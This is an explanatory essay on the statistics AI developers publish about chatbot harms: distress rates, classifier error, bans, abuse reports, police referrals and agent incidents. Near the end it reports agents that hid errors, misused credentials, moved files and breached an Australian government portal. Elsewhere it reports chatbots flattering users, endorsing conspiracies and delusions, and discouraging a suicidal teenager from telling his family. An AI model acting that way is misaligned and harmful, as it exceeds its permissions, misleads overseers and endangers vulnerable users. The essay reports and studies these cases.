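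Using the old error rates to correct a new model's results can make them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a related shortcut of measuring a grading model's error rates once and using them to correct the scores of two models. On a set of biology questions, one model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other. The uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the corrected grades put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The grader was much worse at judging one model's answers than the other's, so a single correction could not fit both. A developer comparing this year's chatbot with last year's could make the same mistake.

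One way to make rates comparable over time is to keep the measurement fixed. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for their grading model before a new ChatGPT model was released and used the same ones afterwards. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than they changed when the next model replaced it, so comparing two single weeks could mislead even with a fixed classifier. A developer that has to change its classifier can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and publish both results. Pinterest sometimes relabels older content after a policy change, but a chatbot developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can relabel only recent ones.

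Anthropic Insights has Claude answer a question about every conversation, even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. Anthropic's August 2026 guidance on reading the results illustrates this with a hypothetical question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that a user who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading suggests a preference for sitting still.

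A question such as "What did the assistant do wrong?" also leads Claude to describe a fault in every conversation. If only 5 conversations in 1,000 contain a real fault, Claude will still describe 1,000 faults, and in a sample of 10,000 it will describe 10,000. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. It advises researchers to let Claude answer "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first.

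Anthropic's instructions for the group descriptions encourage clear statements of harm and favour recall over precision. This is reasonable for a tool meant to find problems, since a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a problem nobody noticed. However, it makes the descriptions poorly suited to measuring how often problems occur, and Anthropic warns against using them that way.

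Wording matters even when a question allows for a negative answer. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, according to the company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The outside teams that used the tool in 2026 couldn't do this, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the University of Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. A less obvious wording problem could go unnoticed.

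### What a report has to state

Fiedler offers a checklist for studies that use a language model as a grader, and most of it applies to usage reports too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a method for calculating intervals that cover both the sample and the uncertain error rates of the model. For readers to judge the rate of a rare harm, a developer needs to state:

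- whether it counted users, conversations or messages, over what period, and whom it left out;
- the full definition of the category, including how it treats borderline cases;
- how it chose the conversations, how many it labelled, and how many cases people confirmed;
- whether the published rate is simply the share that the classifier flagged or a corrected estimate, and how it made the correction;
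- the classifier's recall and false positive rate on real traffic, with intervals, and how many human labels they rest on;
- whether the interval around the published rate reflects sampling error, uncertainty about the classifier, or both;
- any change to the definition, the classifier or its instructions since the last report, with the old and new results for the same conversations.

Fiedler advises researchers to make a weaker claim when the error rates are too uncertain, rather than look for the correction that gives the best result. In the scam example, a developer whose reviewers had checked 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged users could report that at least 84,000 people had asked for help with a scam. It would also have to say that the true number could be close to 400,000.

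## What do the published figures on users in distress show?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many people show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or unhealthy attachment when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI also announced there that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had improved its answers to such users.

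| Subject | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency | 0.01% show possible signs of an emergency |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment | 0.03% show potentially heightened attachment |

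More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of attachment. Some people show more than one sign, so adding these numbers would count them more than once. Depending on the overlap, between 0.15% and 0.37% of users showed at least one of these signs in a week, or roughly 1.2 to 3 million people.

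OpenAI called the shares its "current best estimates" and warned that they might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods and as its users' behaviour changed.

### Users, messages and weeks

For attachment and for psychosis or mania, the share of users who show signs is five to seven times the share of messages that do, because people in distress also use ChatGPT for other things. In July 2025 the average user sent about 26 messages a week. If that was still true in October, a user with signs of psychosis or mania sent about four messages showing those signs in the week, and a user with signs of attachment sent about five.

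The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used a wider definition for messages than for users. Someone who writes "everyone would be better off without me" might be counted in the 0.05% of messages but not in the 0.15% of users. The share of users who express any suicidal thoughts in a week is therefore probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI did not publish that figure.

A weekly share also does not determine how many people are affected over a year. Suppose the same 800 million people use ChatGPT every week, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The yearly share is then 52 × 0.15%, divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows these signs.

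| Weeks per year in which an affected person shows signs | Share of users affected during the year | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 26 | 0.30% | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 0.78% | 6.2 million |
| 2 | 3.9% | 31 million |
| 1 | 7.8% | 62 million |

OpenAI's figure is compatible with both the first row, where a small group is in crisis all year and needs lasting care, and the last, where tens of millions of people each have one very bad week. The company could narrow the range by counting how many different accounts it flags over three months or a year, though it would have to keep a record of those accounts. Classifier errors would inflate this count, because they would tend to wrongly flag different people each week.

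### The missing error rates

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its system flags some conversations by mistake, since it would otherwise miss too many real cases. But it did not publish its classifiers' precision, recall or false positive rate, an uncertainty range for any of the shares, or the number of conversations it had analysed.

These omissions matter a great deal because the shares are so small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 7 in every 10,000 users would produce the 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania even if no user had symptoms. Without the error rates, readers cannot correct the shares for such mistakes.

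OpenAI did publish one measure of agreement, but it concerns ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether an answer to a user in serious distress was desirable. This does not measure how often they would agree that a user was suicidal. Some of that agreement could also be chance, since two clinicians who each approved 70% of answers at random would agree 58% of the time.

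Outsiders have tested a related system, the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents when a teenager's conversation suggests self-harm. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have ended before then, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough.

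The failed alerts are weak evidence about the October 2025 shares. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence to contact a parent than to count someone in a statistic, and a dozen test accounts are too few to estimate recall. The same group, the Youth AI Safety Institute, wrote in an earlier commentary, *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI had not disclosed how often the system fails to send an alert.

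### The claimed improvement in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's main claim was that answers falling short of its standards had become 65–80% less common. It supported this with three kinds of evidence, each using a different comparison.

| Area | Fall in undesired answers in real use, compared with the GPT-5 of August 2025 | Fall according to clinicians, compared with the older GPT-4o | Share of answers that met OpenAI's standards in difficult automated tests, previous and new GPT-5 |
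|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The figures for real use are the most relevant, but OpenAI gave only the relative fall in undesired answers, so a reader cannot work out how many people in crisis still get a bad answer. A 65% fall would leave 7% of answers undesired if the earlier rate was 20%, but only 0.7% if it was 2%. OpenAI also counts any answer that does not fully comply with its guidelines as "undesired", so the category may include minor lapses as well as dangerous advice.

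OpenAI used these guidelines both to train the model and to grade it. This can raise a model's score more than its helpfulness to people, so the clinicians' ratings are a useful second check. The clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers and also found an improvement, of 39–52%. Their figures are smaller but compatible with the larger ones, because they judged difficult conversations and compared the new model with a different predecessor.

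In OpenAI's automated test on suicide conversations, 91% of ChatGPT's answers met the company's standards. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it stated that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI as admitting that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from this test, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, and the standards cover more than helplines.

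Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* places this warning next to the subtitle of OpenAI's post, which advertised the 65–80% improvement. The shares of users in distress did not make OpenAI look good, and they led to headlines about a million suicidal users. But OpenAI also gave readers a reason to think the problem was shrinking, and it published no earlier shares for comparison.

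### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

The 0.15% includes people who tell ChatGPT that they plan to kill themselves, regardless of how ChatGPT affected them. One person might have made the plan months before mentioning it to ChatGPT, which did nothing to cause the distress. Another might have had a passing suicidal thought that became a plan over weeks of conversations in which the chatbot agreed with everything he said. A third might still be in danger but return every night because the conversations ease her distress.

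OpenAI introduced its figures by noting, correctly, that distress exists in all societies, so some of its many users will experience it. But the company did not estimate how many distressed users to expect if ChatGPT had no effect.

For comparison, Platformer cited a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures measure very different things. The American figure counts young adults who had serious thoughts of suicide over a year. OpenAI's covers users of all ages around the world over a week, and counts only those who typed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to the chatbot.

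A useful baseline would be the share of people who plan suicide in a given week, in a population with the same ages, sexes and countries as ChatGPT's users. Researchers would also need to know what share of them would tell a chatbot. Suppose that 0.5% of the comparison population plan suicide in a week and 30% of them would tell ChatGPT. We would then expect OpenAI's figure of 0.15% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If only 10% would tell ChatGPT, we would expect 0.05%, a third of OpenAI's figure.

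Even that excess would not prove that ChatGPT had harmed people, because those already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using ChatGPT, or assign its use at random, as some experiments on well-being do.

Emotional attachment is different because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's category covers attachment that seems to come at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT clearly plays a part in these cases, but a lonely person who withdraws into conversations with it may already have been withdrawing from other people.

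Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within a year to show whether its changes to the model had made these problems less common. A fall would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because the shares are based on signs of distress in conversations. They could rise if a kinder model made suicidal people more willing to confide in it.

### Anthropic's study of emotional support

Four months earlier, Anthropic had published figures on a broader subject in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Researchers used Clio to study about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. They removed requests for written content, such as stories and blog posts, then kept conversations in which people wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay.

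The study was left with 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The 2.9% includes conversations with people who wanted help with a career change or a difficult colleague, so it is not a rate of distress. The study also excluded the reinforcement of delusions and extreme patterns of use, so it neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's figures.

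Anthropic found that people's messages typically became slightly more positive during conversations. In conversations with at least six user messages, a model rated the mood of the first three and the last three. Anthropic described the lack of clear downward spirals as reassuring, but cautioned that it had measured people's language and not their feelings. People often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in calmer terms, which would produce the same pattern even if they felt no better.

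The instructions for rating mood, reproduced in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), raise a more serious doubt. The model had to ignore the subject of a message and judge only the emotion expressed, and the instructions included "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. A user who became calm after deciding to die would therefore count as having improved. Such cases are probably too rare to change the average, but they matter most in a study of harm.

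To check the classification, three people labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback. Claude's label for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for describing broad patterns, but 100 conversations are too few to establish the error rate for a category as small as companionship.

Anthropic also reported that no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few heavy users did not account for the results. This average does not show that heavy users are rare, because it counts only sampled conversations. If the researchers sampled one conversation in 20, someone who had 20 conversations about loneliness in those two weeks would appear in the sample about once. Anthropic acknowledged that such users may exist and that it could not easily study emotional dependence without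 following individuals.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) covered some of what the earlier study had left out. They examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that Claude was weakening people's judgement. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to believe something false, to make value judgements that are not really their own, or to act against their own values.

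A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation was rated severe for its potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at sending a message Claude had drafted.

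| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.33% (1 in 300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045–0.052%) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (95% interval 0.016–0.021%) |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

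The last two rows of the table come closer to measuring harm than anything OpenAI published. In one group of about 50 cases, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Sharma and colleagues believe the true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to the conversation to say what happened next. But wrongly flagged conversations would make the estimates too high.

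The narrow intervals account only for sampling error. When the researchers compared the ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of severity. But a moderate case rated as severe would pass this test, so it does not show that the severe rates are accurate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The researchers advise against treating the results as precise measurements.

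Rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software made up around 40% of the Claude conversations, which lowers the overall rate, but programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. Even if the two chatbots behaved identically in conversations about relationships, Claude could have a lower overall rate because a larger share of its use is for software.

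Readers also cannot compare Anthropic's 1 in 300 conversations with OpenAI's 0.15% of users. Anthropic's category includes people facing bereavement or losing their home, and the study did not link conversations by the same person, so the share of users is unknown. If everyone had ten conversations a week, vulnerable people would be 0.33% of users if they revealed a crisis in all ten, but 3.3% if they did so in only one.

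Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe signs of disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and other explanations are plausible. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have complained less as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so personal conversations made up more of the feedback.

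Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had adopted distorted beliefs. The share was lower than average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A developer that relied on satisfaction scores to find harm would therefore miss many of the people its chatbot had misled.

### No known repeat in 2026

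Neither OpenAI nor any other developer appears to have published newer shares of users in distress than those from October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, described new safety features and lawsuits but did not update the shares. In April, an article from the health news site STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), still used the October 2025 figures.

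OpenAI has since published other usage figures. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented data from Signals, a project that tracks ChatGPT use over time, including how often people use it and for what range of tasks. The company's first report on teenagers followed in October. According to Geo News, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or stopped within five minutes. These figures measure time, which is a poor substitute for distress because a suicidal teenager may need only five minutes to ask a dangerous question.

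*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) found that about 6% of a million conversations were from people who wanted guidance on what to do next. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 2.9% for emotional use because the categories differ. A classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The study measured Claude's behavior but not how many users were in crisis.

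ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put its total users at 1.2 billion in October. Applying the earlier 0.15% to the February figure gives about 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. This assumes that the share stayed the same while both the model and its users changed. A new estimate from OpenAI might not show whether it did, because the company has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

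## What do counts of bans, referrals and incidents show about misuse?

Developers regularly publish how often they ban accounts, report users or hand over data. The table gives the latest totals from Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The exception is OpenAI's police referrals, which the company announced in a blog post that Rijo (2026) examined in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States.

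| January–June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million | No total on its transparency page |
| Reports to NCMEC | 15,079 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for user data | Latest report covers July–December 2025 | 620 for account details, 146 for content, 28 emergencies |
| Referrals to police on the company's own initiative | No total on its transparency page | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |

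These figures all count actions taken by companies or governments, so they leave out misuse that nobody noticed. Government requests are a particularly poor guide to misuse, because police may want a suspect's conversations as evidence of a crime that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

### Why bans are not a rate of abuse

The number of accounts that a developer rightly bans is the product of four factors:

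bans = traffic × abuse rate × detection rate × share acted on

Traffic is the number of active accounts, and the abuse rate is the share of them that break the rules. The detection rate is the share of those rule-breaking accounts that the developer notices. The developer bans some of the accounts it notices and may give the others only a warning.

Suppose a developer has 50 million active accounts and 2% of them, or 1 million, break its rules. It detects 20% of these and bans half of those it detects, or 100,000 accounts. Six months later, a better classifier lets it detect 40%, and it still bans half, or 200,000 accounts. Bans have doubled even though the number of accounts breaking the rules hasn't changed. Other changes can also produce a total of 200,000.

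| What changed | Active accounts | Abuse rate | Detection rate | Share acted on | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 million | 2% | 20% | 50% | 100,000 |
| Better detection | 50 million | 2% | 40% | 50% | 200,000 |
| More users | 100 million | 2% | 20% | 50% | 200,000 |
| Stricter enforcement | 50 million | 2% | 20% | 100% | 200,000 |
| More abuse | 50 million | 4% | 20% | 50% | 200,000 |
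| Less abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement | 50 million | 1% | 50% | 80% | 200,000 |

In the last row bans double although abuse has halved.

The formula also leaves out accounts banned by mistake. With the starting values, 49 million accounts break no rule. If the developer wrongly flags one in a thousand of them and bans half of those it flags, the ban count rises by 24,500, and about one ban in five is wrong.

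### Anthropic's bans since 2025

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The total roughly doubled in the next six months, then rose almost eightfold.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
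| Bans overturned, as a share of appeals | 3% | 3% | 11% |

Anthropic's bans would have risen eightfold, with no change in the abuse rate, if its traffic, its detection rate and the share of accounts it acted on had each doubled. Anthropic publishes its ban total without any of these four figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one contributed.

Anthropic also does not break the bans down by reason. In August 2025 it attributed them to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 it was listing its terms of service and its policy on supported regions as well. Someone who signs up from a country where Claude is not available may therefore count the same as someone who uses Claude to write malicious code. The figures also count accounts rather than people, and one spammer may run thousands of accounts.

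Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed in the first half of 2026, up from about 3% in each half of 2025. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or reviewed appeals more generously. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, and those who had done nothing wrong were presumably more likely to appeal. By Anthropic's own judgement, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, the total would be about 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow that range by rechecking a random sample of its bans, as Meta does to estimate the precision of its removals.

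### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US companies have to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC when they become aware of it, so a company that searches harder will report more. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first half of 2026 it published the number of reports instead, which was 15,079. One report can cover several files, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

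Anthropic's detection methods also changed. In August 2025 it mentioned only hash matching, in which software computes a short code for each file and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. By January 2026 it also used classifiers, which can recognise images that nobody has catalogued. Of the reports in the 2026 figures, hash matching produced 12,614 (84%), classifiers produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254. Since hash matching finds copies of known images, most of these reports concern pictures that users uploaded to Claude, not material that Claude produced.

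OpenAI filed 126,597 reports, about eight times as many as Anthropic. This count doesn't show what share of ChatGPT users were reported, because OpenAI warns that it may file several reports on the same user or the same image, and that the count includes follow-up reports. The reports also cover six months, while ChatGPT's 900 million users are a weekly figure, so dividing one by the other, which gives about 14 reports per 100,000 users, would not produce that share.

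The national totals have the same weaknesses. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law required companies to report it. NCMEC regards the new figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had under-reported. That is probably right, so the increase is weak evidence that trafficking itself grew. Copies also inflate the totals. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

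OpenAI's next figures may rise for a similar reason. On 16 November 2026, it released a new tool for detecting abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. If the tool finds images that older systems missed, OpenAI will report more images even if users upload no more than before.

### Amazon's million reports

The most misleading count so far came from Amazon, which filed about 380,000 of the nearly half a million reports linked to generative AI that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025. NCMEC called the increase alarming, and many people assumed that offenders were using AI to produce abuse images on a huge scale. A researcher writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society wondered what was happening at Amazon.

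Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had scanned public web data before training its models on it, and had reported anything that matched a list of known abuse images. No user of an Amazon model was involved. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* attributes the confusion partly to NCMEC's form, which had a single box for "Generative AI". Companies ticked it both when they found an old photograph in their training data and when they caught a user making a new image.

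This second explanation, that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of real abuse images, was also mostly wrong. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its tool had flagged 1,098,047 files in 2025. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of them as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

Amazon's tool produced 250 false reports for every true one. Its false positive rate is unknown because Amazon did not disclose how many files it scanned, but if it scanned 10 billion, the tool wrongly flagged only one innocent file in 9,000.

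NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, about 1.1 million of them from Amazon. More than 182,000 of the remaining reports, or about 12% of the total, involved offenders who possessed AI-made abuse material, made it or tried to make it. NCMEC's *The work never stops* adds that more than 12,000 of the reports from sources other than Amazon also concerned images found in training data.

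Amazon's reports had no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. NCMEC also says that most reports from some other companies, including Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, and xAI, the developer of Grok, lacked enough detail to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026. A company could therefore file fewer reports than before and still help the police more.

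### Referrals to the police

Companies may also refer a user to the police when the user seems likely to hurt someone. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many led to an arrest, which countries were involved, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

OpenAI says its referrals help disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities there held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. He denies the accusation, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's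 life, but the accusation remains unproven. OpenAI counts the referral the same as any other in its total.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes two other cases. In September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic alerted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The following February, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. A count of referrals would include the Florida case, whether or not the woman meant what she wrote, but not the Tumbler Ridge case.

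The number of referrals also depends on the company's threshold for making them. In 2025, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, reviewers could refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the company did not refer cases of self-harm. By April 2026, OpenAI said its criteria were flexible enough that a user need not reveal a target, a method and a time. If that flexibility made reviewers more likely to contact the police, referrals would rise even if threats did not. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six large US AI companies and found that none disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral or whether the company tells the user afterwards.

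Staffing may also limit the number of referrals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the OpenAI team that reads disturbing conversations is tiny and cannot keep up. When reviewers have a backlog, hiring more of them can raise the number of referrals.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure. A second report would at least let readers compare two periods, if OpenAI counts the same things in both.

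### Case reports on scams, hacking and influence campaigns

Developers describe some of their investigations in detail. Anthropic's Transparency Hub links to reports on malicious uses of Claude, including a cyber espionage campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted a supposed research institute based in Israel. Investigators started from AI-written social media posts and found a website with copied and misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia.

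Investigations like this go beyond the developer's own records. OpenAI looked at what the operators did outside ChatGPT and concluded that they had probably reached relatively small audiences, which a count of bans could not show. In October it described two further campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The Record reported that some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments appeared to attract little attention.

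However, the developer chooses which cases to investigate and which to publish. OpenAI's investigators did not look for psychological distress at first, so an archive of their early cases would have suggested that it was not a problem. A developer with twice as many investigators could publish twice as many cases, even if misuse had not grown.

### Incidents involving agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as running programs, visiting websites and logging in to accounts. They can cause harm that no user asked for. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports of worrying model behaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework. The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls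 Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) notes that these were unreleased models in training or testing. Even a perfect analysis of customers' conversations would therefore have missed all six incidents.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

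The best-known incident took place in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. At the end of that month it apologised, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce on cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

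Readers cannot calculate a rate from the 19 cases, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks its agents performed. The rate would be one in a million if they performed 19 million tasks, but one in a thousand if they performed 19,000. Hours of work, or the number of times an agent logged in to an outside system, might be a better denominator than tasks, since an agent that works for two days has more chances to do damage than one that works for two minutes.

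The delay distorts any trend. A count of published incidents made in August would have missed the Medicare breach and understated the number of incidents in June. The small number of known cases from August and September may mean that agents behaved better, or only that OpenAI had not yet found or published the later ones. The total of nineteen is therefore a minimum. It also counts a model that hid an error the same as one that broke into a government system.

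Disclosing cases makes OpenAI look worse than a competitor that discloses nothing. Other developers that publish fewer cases may have safer agents, or they may be looking for problems less carefully.

### When outsiders can do the counting

In early 2026, users made sexualised images of real people with Grok. Unlike most chatbot output, these images appeared publicly on the social network X, so outsiders could count them without xAI's help.

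When a model's images are public, researchers can count both the harmful images and the total. Suppose Grok posts a million images in a week and researchers pick 5,000 of them at random. If they judge 500 to be sexualised, they can estimate that Grok posted about 100,000 such images, with a 95% interval from 92,000 to 108,000. Another team that prefers a narrower definition can label the same 5,000 images again. Outsiders cannot make or recheck such estimates from Anthropic's ban counts or OpenAI's referral counts.

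This kind of count misses images that people made in private or that X removed before anyone collected them. It also doesn't give the number of victims, since one person may appear in hundreds of images. Because the images were on a social network, researchers could in principle also look at how many people had seen each one, which matters to the person pictured. If Grok had delivered the same images only in private chats, outsiders would have had to rely on xAI's own figures and on complaints from people who happened to find pictures of themselves.

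## Which harms cannot be read from usage data?

A developer's record of a conversation ends with the last message. Much of the harm that chatbots may cause happens later or to somebody else, and some of it looks like ordinary use in the record.

### Harm after the conversation

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested calling a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Of them, nine went to hospital and three died.

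OpenAI held these conversations, and searching them could have revealed that someone was in danger, but not who later died or went to hospital. An account may become inactive because its user has died, recovered, gone on holiday or switched to another chatbot.

### Harm that builds slowly

Some of the people in the Times investigation used ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks or months. The chatbot convinced a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies. A classifier might well have labelled one of his early messages as a maths question. To notice the change, a developer has to follow the same person across conversations, which intrudes more on privacy than sorting separate conversations does.

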